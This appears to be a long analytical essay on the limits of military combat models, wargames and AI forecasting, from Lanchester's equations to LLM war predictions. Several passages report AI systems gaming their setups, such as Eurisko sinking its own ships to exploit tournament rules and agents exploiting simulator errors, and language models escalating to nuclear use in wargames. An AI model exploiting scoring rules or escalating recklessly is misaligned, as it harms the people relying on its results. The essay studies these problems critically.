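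Dinges got a better fit for Kursk by counting only the units that were fighting on each day. The linear law then reached an *R*² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54, and the square law, which Lanchester had intended for modern battle, 0.29. This helps historians more than planners, who don't know in advance which units will be fighting on a given day.

Lucas and Dinges improved the fit even more by splitting Kursk into phases according to what the Germans were doing (attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending against counterattacks, or withdrawing). With separate coefficients for each phase, all three laws reached an *R*² of about 0.8. But a model with no law, which gave each phase its own average daily loss, also reached 0.8, so troop numbers added almost nothing once the phase was known. An earlier study of the 1950 Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea had found that the square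 law failed with constant coefficients, and that the data looked more like three separate battles of about a week each.

Pincombe and colleagues found a physical reason why headcounts explain so little. Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers to stand for the number of shots, but from the fourth day at Kursk, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many Germans were in action. Soviet losses closely followed the tonnage of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet troops (a correlation of 0.89), as expected under the linear law if bullets cause the losses. The researchers also counted more than 700 theoretical developments of Lanchester's ideas over ninety years, none of them validated for complex land battles.

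A planner who wants to forecast losses with these equations therefore needs each side's coefficients for each phase and the date when one phase ends and the next begins, both of which depend partly on the enemy commander's decisions.

### Dupuy's models and their hit rate

Counts of soldiers and weapons are poor predictors of who wins a battle. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) state in *The Base of Sand Problem* that historical battle outcomes have borne no relationship to the raw ratio of forces, but that they do make sense after an analyst adjusts for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian, spent decades trying to quantify those adjustments.

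Dupuy's *Quantified Judgment Model* (QJM) calculates each side's combat power as

*P* = *S* × *V* × *CEV*

*S* is a score for the force's weapons, based on factors such as range and rate of fire. *V* combines multipliers for circumstances such as terrain, weather and whether the defenders have dug in. *CEV*, the *combat effectiveness value*, represents leadership, training, morale and other human qualities. The side with the greater combat power should win. If an attacker scores 120 and a defender scores 100 in a position that multiplies its strength by 1.5, the defender has 150 before CEV is included. The attacker then needs a CEV more than 1.25 times the defender's to win.

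*Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2017) lists the battles used to build and test Dupuy's model. His organisation built it on 60 engagements of the Second World War and tested it in 1973 on 21 more, reporting 95 per cent accuracy. It then compared the model with all 52 significant engagements of the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 and reported more than 90 per cent. A 1979 test covered 66 engagements, 35 of them from the original 81. The model predicted the winner in about 85 per cent of the 66. Its errors were about 15 per cent for the speed of advance, up to 40 per cent for casualties and about 80 per cent for tank losses.

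Some of these figures are probably too high. Lawrence, who tested the model for the Dupuy Institute, which sells it, acknowledges in the notes that some details were never recorded. The 1973 figures probably count correctly predicted winners, but no report explains them. They also seem to reflect the results after the builders had used the tests to correct the model. The figure for all 81 battles was 93 per cent, so the model apparently did slightly better on the 21 new battles than on the 60 it had learned from. Models usually do worse on new cases. With only 21 new battles, this could be luck, but it is also what one would expect if the builders had kept adjusting the model.

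Dupuy's successor model, the *Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model* (TNDM), dates from 1990 and uses differential equations to follow a battle continuously. Dupuy used it that December to forecast US losses in the coming Gulf War. In 1996 the Dupuy Institute tested it on 76 battalion-sized engagements fought between 1918 and the 1980s. This was a fairer test, since historians had collected the data for other purposes and nobody adjusted the model beforehand. The institute's *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)* (2019) reports that, excluding the First World War battles, the model picked the right winner 75 per cent of the time without human factors and 90 per cent of the time with them.

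The 75 per cent figure is the better guide to what the model can forecast, because the institute got the 90 per cent by running the model, comparing the output with what had happened, setting the effectiveness values accordingly, and running it again on the same battles. The institute acknowledges that this would make the exercise meaningless unless each army's value stayed fairly consistent across several battles, and it lists the values so that readers can check.

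The method makes sense in the middle of a long war, when a staff could estimate two armies' relative quality from a few months of fighting and use it for the next battle. At the start of a war between armies that have not fought each other for seventy years, the staff has no recent battles to estimate from. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites a Hungarian officer who doubts that anyone can quantify such qualities well enough to predict a battle. South African mathematicians have also found inconsistencies in the formula Dupuy used to calculate them.

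A model can also stop matching old battles when its builders update it. When Dupuy revised the weapon scores in 1990 to handle modern tanks, the new formula undervalued Second World War tanks by about 75 per cent relative to other weapons of the time. The institute now scores tanks by the old method for that war and by the new method for modern wars. Good results on Kursk are therefore weak evidence that the tank scores an analyst would use today are accurate.

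Despite these faults, Dupuy's models have been tested more than the official models. Lawrence wrote in 2010 that he knew of no Pentagon combat model that had been validated more than once, and that most had never been validated.

### Campaign models and the base of sand

Dupuy's models usually cover one battle at a time. Campaign models link many battles into one war. Examples are the Joint Integrated Contingency Model (JICM) from the research institute RAND and the US Air Force's Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM).

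A typical model advances one period at a time, perhaps half a day. In each period, it simulates air missions, using kill probabilities to determine which aircraft return and what they destroy. It then delivers the supplies that got through and uses the ratio of ground forces in each sector to calculate losses and movement. The results become the starting point for the next period, so a coefficient that is slightly too high on the first day distorts every later day.

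Some of these programs, including STORM, draw random numbers, and analysts run them many times to get a spread of results. All the runs use the same coefficients and the same rules for how commanders behave, so the spread doesn't account for the possibility that a coefficient or a rule is wrong. If China lost in 900 of 1,000 runs, that would not establish that it had a 90 per cent chance of losing a real war.

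Davis and Blumenthal, who had both built such models, wrote the best-known criticism of them in 1990 and updated it during the Gulf War. They told the Pentagon that many of its models stood on "a base of sand". According to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch had made a similar complaint in 1975, when he urged RAND's readers to move talent from building models to collecting evidence.

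Much of the evidence concerned how organisations chose models. An office often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster, or because its results agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer involved. Sponsors liked detail, so modellers built their models up from individual weapons, which sometimes produced loss rates far above any in history. When studies contradicted each other, sponsors didn't ask why. In 1989, estimates of the fewest divisions NATO needed to hold its front ranged from 15 to 45.

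Officers also learned false lessons from models. Many theatre wargames undervalued surprise, speed and flank attacks, so players wrongly concluded that an offensive fails without a large numerical advantage. Others divided the map into large hexagons with average terrain, which led officers to believe that passable regions were impassable. Games often limited Soviet units to the speeds that Western armies thought possible, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks.

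The models were also built for a particular war, with nearly all the effort going into modelling a Soviet attack on West Germany. In November 1990 the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, but most of the analysts' models dealt almost only with defence. Analysts could not use them to work out what a successful offensive would need.

Davis and Blumenthal recommended a national office to sponsor historical research, experiments and open comparison of models. Thirty-four years later, Probasco and colleagues found that most such models still lacked adequate validation. Poor management is partly to blame, but validation is also difficult because nobody can rerun a theatre war and historians have recorded very few well enough to check a model against.

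### CSIS's Taiwan wargames

Wargames take their combat results from the same mixture of old battles and weapon tests. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the most detailed public example, a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran 24 times.

Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains that the designers used two methods to write the rules. In the "method of history", they looked for a similar operation in the past. They based China's capacity to land troops on Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, and its ships' unloading speed on American landings late in the Second World War. In the "method of Pk" (probability of kill), they used weapon data to calculate, for example, how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airfield. Most rules combined the two.

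The unloading rate matters a great deal because in these games the invasion usually fails when the troops ashore run short of supplies. American crews in 1944 and 1945 had years of practice, while China has never attempted a landing on this scale. But China has large civilian ferries that vehicles can drive straight off, which the Americans lacked. Inexperience would make China's unloading slower and the ferries would make it faster, and which effect is larger can't be determined from the historical record.

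In a typical game, each turn covered three and a half days and the whole game three or four weeks. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but with very heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and ten to twenty other large warships. About 90 per cent of aircraft losses happened on the ground.

These results are not a forecast that China would lose. CSIS ran its base scenario, with the assumptions it thought most likely, only three times. Even three failed invasions would prove little. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a side with a 63 per cent chance of winning each play would still lose all three 5 per cent of the time. The other 21 games varied the assumptions in ways the designers chose. Had they added ten more games in which Japan stays out, China would have won a larger share without any change in the real danger.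 All 24 games also used the same combat rules, so an error in the unloading rate would affect every game.

Other Taiwan games have ended very differently. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review of games played between 2016 and 2023, found outcomes ranging from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. American and Taiwanese chances worsened over the period. Officers have hinted at bad results in classified games. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2021 that an American concept had "failed miserably" against a team playing China. Cancian and colleagues point out that outsiders can't interpret such remarks because they seldom learn the year in which the game was set, often two decades ahead, or whether the designers chose an unusually hard case to test the limits of the force.

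Players on both sides of the CSIS games looked for ways to win, but they played military commanders and couldn't make political or nuclear decisions. According to the report, everything else depends on the assumption that Taiwan keeps fighting until American forces arrive.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) reports on 26 later CSIS games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Computer modules worked out which ships would sail to Taiwan, how many would arrive and how much electricity the island could then generate. The modules ran for one week of game time, then the players saw the results and decided again. In some of the games, CSIS gave the two sides more freedom by letting them choose their own level of violence. Mark Cancian said at CSIS's *Report Launch* that some teams escalated to heavy fighting and others found a way to back down. A planner can learn from this that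 both outcomes are possible under the same rules, but the number of teams that went each way depends on who was playing.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Opponents who are free to choose their own moves can also embarrass a wargame's organisers. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge to test new American ideas about fast, networked warfare. The exercise combined live units with simulation, involved more than 13,000 participants and cost about 250 million dollars. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, representing a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

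The Blue side, which played the United States, expected to listen in on Red's communications. Van Riper, who commanded Red, sent orders by motorcycle courier instead. When Blue's fleet came close, Red struck first with many cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats, and sank sixteen ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the ships and started again. They also restricted Red. For example, it had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and it could not fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped aside and later complained that the exercise had become scripted. The command's final report acknowledged that the limits on Red had eventually determined the outcome.

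General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart by arguing that a side killed on the first day would learn nothing over the next thirteen. That is a good argument for training, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise. But a Blue victory after the restart was not evidence that the new ideas worked, because the organisers had ruled out the moves that might have defeated Blue.

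Red's attack was weak evidence too, because it happened only once and the number of ships sunk depended on the simulation's rules about how many missiles a fleet can shoot down. Different rules might have saved the carrier. The attack was useful because it revealed a possibility Blue's planners had overlooked, that an enemy might attack first and stay off the radio. They could take that possibility seriously regardless of exactly how many ships sank.

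### Comparing options instead of forecasting

Many people who build and use these tools accept most of the criticism but say it misses the tools' purpose. Davis and Blumenthal wanted military models to serve as "mechanisms for exploration" rather than "answer machines". They describe a RAND study of how to defend Kuwait and Saudi Arabia after the Gulf War, which relied mainly on a Macintosh spreadsheet. Officials and officers used the spreadsheet to learn which variables mattered most, and nobody needed its exact output. A 1988 congressional publication quoted by Gallitelli said that neither the model of a war in Europe it discussed nor any other quantitative method could predict the outcome of a real conflict. Analysts could still use such models to compare forces.

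A model can rank two options correctly even when its estimates for both are wrong. Suppose a model overstates the accuracy of enemy missiles by a fifth, and a staff uses it to compare how much damage two air bases would suffer. It will overstate the damage at both, but the base with the lower estimate will probably still be the one that would suffer less.

This does not work for every comparison. For example, the government of the army of 700 facing 1,000 might be able to pay either for 300 more soldiers or for training that makes its 700 soldiers 1.7 times as effective. The extra soldiers produce a draw under both laws. The training leads to defeat under the square law, with 409 enemy soldiers left, and to victory under the linear law, with 112 of the army's own soldiers left. The choice between numbers and quality is one of the most common in defence planning, and here the better option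 depends on which law is true, which the Ardennes and Kursk data could not settle.

Analysts can test for this problem by changing the doubtful assumption and checking whether the ranking stays the same. The CSIS designers did a version of this when they varied their scenarios. They concluded that American fighters could not take part effectively without bases in Japan. That follows largely from distance and fuel, so it would hold even if the unloading rate or the loss tables were badly wrong. They also concluded that the Air Force should harden its airfields and spread out its aircraft. This depends on the accuracy of Chinese missiles, which test data can help estimate, and a stealth fighter parked in the open is no harder to hit than an old one. The claim that Taiwan's army could contain the beachhead is much less secure, because it depends on landing rates from earlier wars and on how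 well troops who have never been in a war would fight.

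## AI trained on simulated wars and on writing about war

The records of the Ardennes and Kursk were not enough to determine the few coefficients in Lanchester's equations. Modern AI systems have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so they need many more examples. Because there have been too few wars to provide them, developers can train a program on simulated fighting, which they can repeat as often as they like, or on what people have written about war.

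### Learning to fight in a simulator

In *reinforcement learning*, the program that learns, called an agent, begins by acting almost at random. At each step it receives a description of the simulated situation and chooses an action. The simulator works out the result, and a scoring rule written by the developers might add points for hitting an enemy or remove them for losing an aircraft. Training adjusts the agent so that it more often chooses the actions that led to high scores. The agent usually fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace.

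The best-documented American example is DARPA's work on air combat. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, eight teams entered AI agents that flew simulated F-16s and fought with guns only. The winning agent, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five times out of five. Heron's engineers said the agent had trained on about four billion simulations, equal to about twelve years of flying. That works out to roughly a tenth of a second per simulation, so they were evidently counting moments of flight instead of whole fights.

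Some of its success came from the simulator. The agent often attacked head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide. It also always received the opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to see or estimate. DARPA then moved to flight tests. Between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers flew agents in a modified F-16 on 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. By the end, an agent had flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16.

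The engineers could find the simulator's errors because they had a real aircraft to compare it with. The live exercises that Ender's Foundry draws on can similarly correct a simulator's figures for how fast a unit moves or how often a radio fails. But they provide little evidence about when frightened troops stop fighting.

### More runs, same assumptions

Suppose a plan has a 50 per cent chance of success in reality, but a faulty simulator gives it 70 per cent. If a staff runs the simulator *N* times and counts the wins, the typical error of its estimate is

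√(0.2² + 0.7 × 0.3 / *N*)

The 0.2 is the simulator's own error, and the other term is random error, which shrinks as the number of runs increases. The typical error is 20.5 percentage points with 100 runs and 20.0 with a million, so the extra runs make the staff more certain of an answer that is still about as wrong.

Training an agent adds a further problem because the agent searches for whatever scores best. Suppose many plans would each succeed half the time in reality, but the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically 10 points up or down. The table shows the score an agent can expect from the highest-scoring plan.

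| Plans tried | Simulated chance of success of the best-looking plan | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 50% |

The more plans the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator greatly overrates. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. A human staff that compares three plans suffers from it too, but much less.

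In 1981 a program called Eurisko exploited a wargame in this way. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used it to enter a national tournament in which players designed fleets of imaginary warships under a long set of rules. After many nights of simulated battles, Eurisko settled on a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships, which won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. This time its fleet sank its own damaged ships, because the rules based a fleet's agility partly on its slowest ships. No admiral would do this with crews on board, but the rules included no penalty for losing crews.

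Engineers who train robots in simulation partly guard against the simulator's errors by varying uncertain numbers, such as friction or weight, from run to run. The agent then has to find behaviour that works across the whole range. A military simulator could vary missile accuracy and unloading rates in the same way. This protects against errors the designers suspect, but not against something they left out, such as an ally closing its airfields.

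Evidence from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another for control of Europe, suggests that simulated opponents are a poor substitute for people. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that Anton Bakhtin and colleagues reached superhuman play in versions without communication, but their 2021 paper limits that result to a two-player version. In the seven-player game, an agent that had learned only by playing copies of itself adopted a style of play that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. A strategy that beats every simulated opponent is also safe against a human when there are only two players, but success among seven depends on the other players' habits, and an agent can't learn human habits from copies of itself. Wars with allies, neutral states and wavering governments are more like the seven-player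 game.

China has a particularly strong reason to rely on simulation because it has not fought a major war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew after about a month. Its missile force, modern navy and modern air force have no combat record. In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* described a virtual commander that engineers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built for large computer wargames. The program takes the top commander's place because senior officers seldom have time for long series of simulated campaigns. The engineers modelled its experience, personality and even flaws on those of human commanders, and they confine it to the laboratory.

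That design makes the program useful for rehearsing staff work. But its builders had no record of how a Chinese commander would run a modern joint campaign, so they had to guess how the program and its simulated enemy should behave. American designers have the same problem with naval war, because the US Navy last fought an enemy of comparable strength in 1945.

### What a language model can learn from books about war

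A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including memoirs, official histories, news reports and military manuals. Together these cover nearly every recorded war, but those wars still provide only a small number of outcomes. Thousands of books describe the Normandy landings, for example, but they all describe the same success, so they are no more independent of one another than daily records from a single war.

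Books about war offer explanations that a table of wars lacks. A language model may learn from them which of several possible causes decided a past war, but it also picks up the historians' mistakes. There are also more books about famous wars than obscure ones, and probably more about crises that ended in war than about those that ended quietly.

It is hard to test what a model has learned by asking whether a past crisis, such as Suez in 1956, will lead to war, because the model has already read how the crisis ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome didn't reliably work.

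Such results can easily mislead. In an early test, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 to forecast the next month's violence in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. They converted GPT-4's forecast deaths into one of four labels, such as "escalate" or "stable conflict", and the label was right for 73 per cent of months in Ethiopia and 83 per cent in Somalia. The researchers took this as a sign of useful knowledge, but their other measures for the two countries match those of a program that gives every month the same label.

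Recent news helped in some countries. With summaries of the previous three months and weekly death counts, GPT-4's average error fell from 218 deaths to 94 in Israel and from 176 to 97 in Iran. The error did not fall in Ethiopia, and in Somalia it rose from 326 to 363. Both models are now old. The researchers also cite Mueller and Rauh (2018), who found that the mix of topics in newspapers gave some warning of violence even in countries with no previous conflict, where models based on past deaths have no data to use.

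### Five models and the first week of the Iran war

The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 allowed a cleaner test, because the leading models had finished training before it started. Li and colleagues chose eleven points in time between 27 February and 6 March. For each point, they collected news articles published before it, from 158 articles at the first to 1,787 at the last, and gave the models as much recent text as fit within a fixed limit. They put 42 questions with checkable answers to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, once each, and asked for a probability every time.

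Each forecast scored one minus the distance between its probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event had happened by the cut-off and 0 if it had not. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happened scored 0.8. The five models averaged 0.72 over all questions, while always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.50. GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the other four between 0.73 and 0.75.

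| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, shipping and trade | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and early fighting | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries, nuclear risks | 13 | 0.67 |
| Iran's leadership and diplomacy | 7 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics. This is plausible, since it is easier to predict that a halt in gas exports will raise prices than to predict whether a new leader will fight or negotiate. But the comparison uses only nine questions in one group and seven in the other, and scores within each group ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9. Some of the economic questions were also easy, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production. No human forecasters answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether a score of 0.72 is good.

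The score is also a poor test of calibration because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who gives 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one who gives 100 per cent has an expected score of 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score can overrate the more assertive models.

Some of the models' answers contradicted each other. On 27 February the models put the chance of direct US strikes on Iran at 75 to 90 per cent, which was a good forecast. When asked separately whether Washington could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, GPT-5.4 gave about 60 per cent and Gemini about 65. The word "could" leaves some room, but the two outcomes can hardly both be likely. An officer who asked only the first question would have got a different picture from one who asked only the second.

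Li and colleagues asked the models how the conflict would end. Before the strikes, every model forecast a fairly quick settlement. In the first days of the war, their estimates of when the heavy fighting would end ranged from one to four weeks (GPT-5.4) to two to eight weeks (Claude). By 6 March most had moved to four to eight weeks for a fragile pause, and months or years for a lasting settlement. US forces were still striking targets 38 days into the war, and The Economist described an uneasy truce in mid-May. The shortest timelines were wrong, but the longer ones were reasonable. The models did worse on diplomacy. GPT-5.4 had forecast an interim agreement within one to three months, but *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (Naik, 2026) reported that in mid-June Iran was still disputing President Trump's statement that the two sides were about to sign one.

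The same study contains evidence that AI systems do not simply replay the last war. Israel, Iran and the United States had fought for twelve days in June 2025, with fairly limited strikes and a restrained Iranian response to the American attack. A model that copied this precedent would have forecast another short exchange. On 28 February the five models instead put the probability of a broader campaign at between 65 and 85 per cent, and one followed. Claude's answer called the June war a misleading template, on the grounds that a government that had survived one American attack would be less afraid of the next. Gemini's answer made a similar argument.

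Two things weaken this evidence. First, the argument was already in the articles the models were given. Claude's answer to another question that day credits it to analysts in those articles and names a think-tank commentary. The model's good choice among the opinions it was given is useful, but human experts had seen the change first. Second, later news seems to have leaked in. The same answer, for 28 February, mentions that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the paper dates to 3 March. It also mentions Iranian missile strikes on US bases, although the question was whether Iran would retaliate. This may have happened because the researchers filtered articles by publication time, and news sites often update pages after publishing them. The published scores don't show how many other answers benefited.

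### Language models as wargame players

Armed forces can seldom run a wargame with human players more than a few dozen times. Language models can play the same game hundreds of times overnight, so researchers have begun to use them as players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries and found that the models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict.

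Payne ran a more elaborate version, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear states through more than 300 turns of crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

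League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but got a different one. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border and let the AI players set their own aims. The states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the last version, they explicitly told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

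League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Payne's result. If every game had a 95 per cent chance of nuclear use, three in a row without it would occur about once in 8,000 attempts. The cause is probably a difference between the games themselves. They suggest two possibilities, the missing objective and the fact that their players could write any move they liked while Payne's chose from a menu, but they can't tell which was responsible.

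There are two quite different explanations for AI escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the training text, which they think contains a lot of writing about coercion and deterrence and little about backing down. If they are right, a model's advice will lean toward escalation in any crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives are responsible, in which case a planner could change the behaviour by rewriting a sentence of the instructions. That explanation isn't reassuring either, because a commander's staff normally gives its software an objective too.

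Smaller changes also affect the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also cites work that found models generally favour Western countries over Russia. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the cultural associations of a language can strengthen restraint. Given the same crisis, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

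Models from different companies also behave differently. In a 2025 study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a game where players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini was ruthless towards cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. Payne found similar patterns in newer models in the nuclear games. GenAI.mil offers both Gemini and ChatGPT, so two officers who ask how an enemy is likely to respond may get different predictions depending on which model they use.

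Human players also vary, so a fair test has to compare the models with them. A 2024 study compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive, very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and unable to represent real differences between opponents. Touchent quotes a milder passage from the study, which describes the models' responses as ones that "can be more aggressive". Either way, running a hundred games between copies of one model is more like interviewing one person a hundred times than sampling a hundred commanders.

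### AI against expert human forecasters

Language models have improved quickly at general forecasting. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The ten best AI systems are combined into one team, and a score of zero means that they did as well as the team of professionals. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, a clear defeat. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that it scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. Professionals still took the first four places when everyone competed individually.

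Other comparisons also suggest that some AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to all, for the first time (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026)). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers the best models close to the best humans on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

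The ForecastBench result has two weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates how they would do today, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which represents the superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the answer, makes this its main objection in *Not So Fast*. Some questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters in *The Copier Line* and found that none, human or machine, clearly beat the price they had been given. Anyone who copies the price will look skilled, so a near tie on these questions is weak evidence of equal skill.

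The professionals led only narrowly in the summer contest, which matters to a headquarters because very few commanders have ten professional forecasters to consult. But the systems that nearly matched them were more elaborate than an ordinary chatbot. The leading entries search for news, run several models and combine the answers. Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which give one model a standard prompt and a news summary, and none of them reached the top ten in the spring. An officer who types a question into a chat window is using something closer to these simpler bots.

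General questions are also an easy test of a model's ability to forecast war. Metaculus instructs its bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for an average question, but it lowers the forecast probability of an invasion that is about to happen. ForecastBench includes automatically generated questions about ACLED's counts of political violence, and many AI systems probably outperform superforecasters on its data questions as a whole. But those counts mostly measure violence already under way. The organisers would need many new wars, or many years, to test forecasts of whether a war will start.

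### What RAND offers

In February 2026 RAND, the research institute behind the campaign model JICM, completed an AI forecasting system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF). In May, in response to a question from The Economist, ISF estimated a 20 per cent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or lose power by the end of the year, a higher figure than many experts would have given. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, called ISF "the better crystal ball" that policymakers had long wanted. He also said that the forecast used no classified intelligence, and that its inputs and outputs had not gone through the vetting that officials normally require.

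The name also refers to a method in which people do much of the work. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman combine scenario planning, in which experts imagine how events might unfold, with crowd forecasting. The experts identify signs that each scenario is coming true and turn them into precise questions. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer, and the experts revise their scenarios as events settle the questions. Naik reports that the AI system also draws partly on the pooled opinions of non-specialists.

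Pooling opinions generally has a good record. RAND's own crowd forecasting programme, now closed, collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. RAND's archive of the 298 scored questions shows how accurate that crowd was, but RAND appears to have published no comparable record for ISF. The Iranian forecast can't show how accurate ISF is, because the regime could survive to the end of December whether the true risk of its fall was 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

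Vassalo goes further and claims that the system in Naik's report can show policymakers how sanctions, diplomacy or support for civil society would change the probabilities. This is harder than forecasting. Governments often impose sanctions on regimes that are already in trouble, so a system trained on the record may find that sanctions and collapse go together even if sanctions have no effect. To measure the effect of sanctions, an analyst needs to compare similar regimes that did and did not face them, and there are few such cases.

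Commercial vendors' claims are even harder to assess. The risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft released its Predictive War Index to clients in late May 2026, three months after the war with Iran began. The company trained the index on data from 1995 to 2022 and told Naik that the index would have put the chance of war in Iran at 66 per cent in early January. The training data exclude the war, but the company knew about it when it released the index and may have chosen among several versions with that knowledge. Naik also does not report how many of the countries that stayed at peace would have scored as high in January.

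## What happens when the next war differs from the last

A model fitted to past wars helps with a new one only if the new war resembles them in the conditions its predictions depend on. Suppose an analyst studied tank battles in open country and found that attackers with three times as many tanks as the defender usually won. An army now plans an attack with the same advantage across a flooded river delta. None of the battles studied took place on such ground, so the case is out-of-distribution and the analyst has no evidence that the rule applies.

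Suppose the army attacks in open country, again with three tanks to one. This time the defender has cheap drones that can find and hit tanks many kilometres behind the front, and the attack fails. The conditions in the analyst's table looked familiar but led to a different result. This change in how conditions lead to results is a *regime shift*. Statisticians write unfamiliar conditions as a change in P(*x*), the probability of meeting conditions *x*, and a regime shift as a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability of result *y* under those conditions.

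A staff can often spot unfamiliar conditions before a battle. Software can compare the planned operation with the training cases and flag, for example, that none involved flooded ground. It can't warn of a regime shift in the same way, because the conditions look normal and the change shows only in the results.

Those results take time to arrive. Suppose a model gives each attack an 80 per cent chance of success, but the true rate has fallen to 40 per cent. A failure is three times as likely under the new rate as under the old one (60 per cent against 20), and a success is half as likely. A staff that initially put the chance of such a change at 1 per cent would need to see about twelve attacks, on average, before judging it as likely as not. A brigade may see twelve attacks in a month, but a government has to decide whether to invade a country before it has seen any.

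Many regime shifts come from a cause that nobody recorded because it had never varied. If no army in the training data had drones, the data has no column for them. Adding one would not help, because a model cannot learn the effect of drones from a column of zeros.

### An enemy that studies the last war

Unlike the weather, an enemy can study the same past wars as the modeller and change its plans in response to a forecast. Suppose attackers can take a northern or a southern route, and 70 per cent of past attackers went north. A defender who always expects the northern route will be right 70 per cent of the time until the enemy notices where the reserves are. The enemy will then go south, and the forecast will fail every time. If the routes are equally good and both sides reason well, the attacker should choose at random, and no record of past choices will help the defender predict the route.

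Real routes are seldom equally good. Roads, fuel and water limit what an enemy can do, so some patterns from past wars remain useful. But it is hard to tell which choices an enemy can change.

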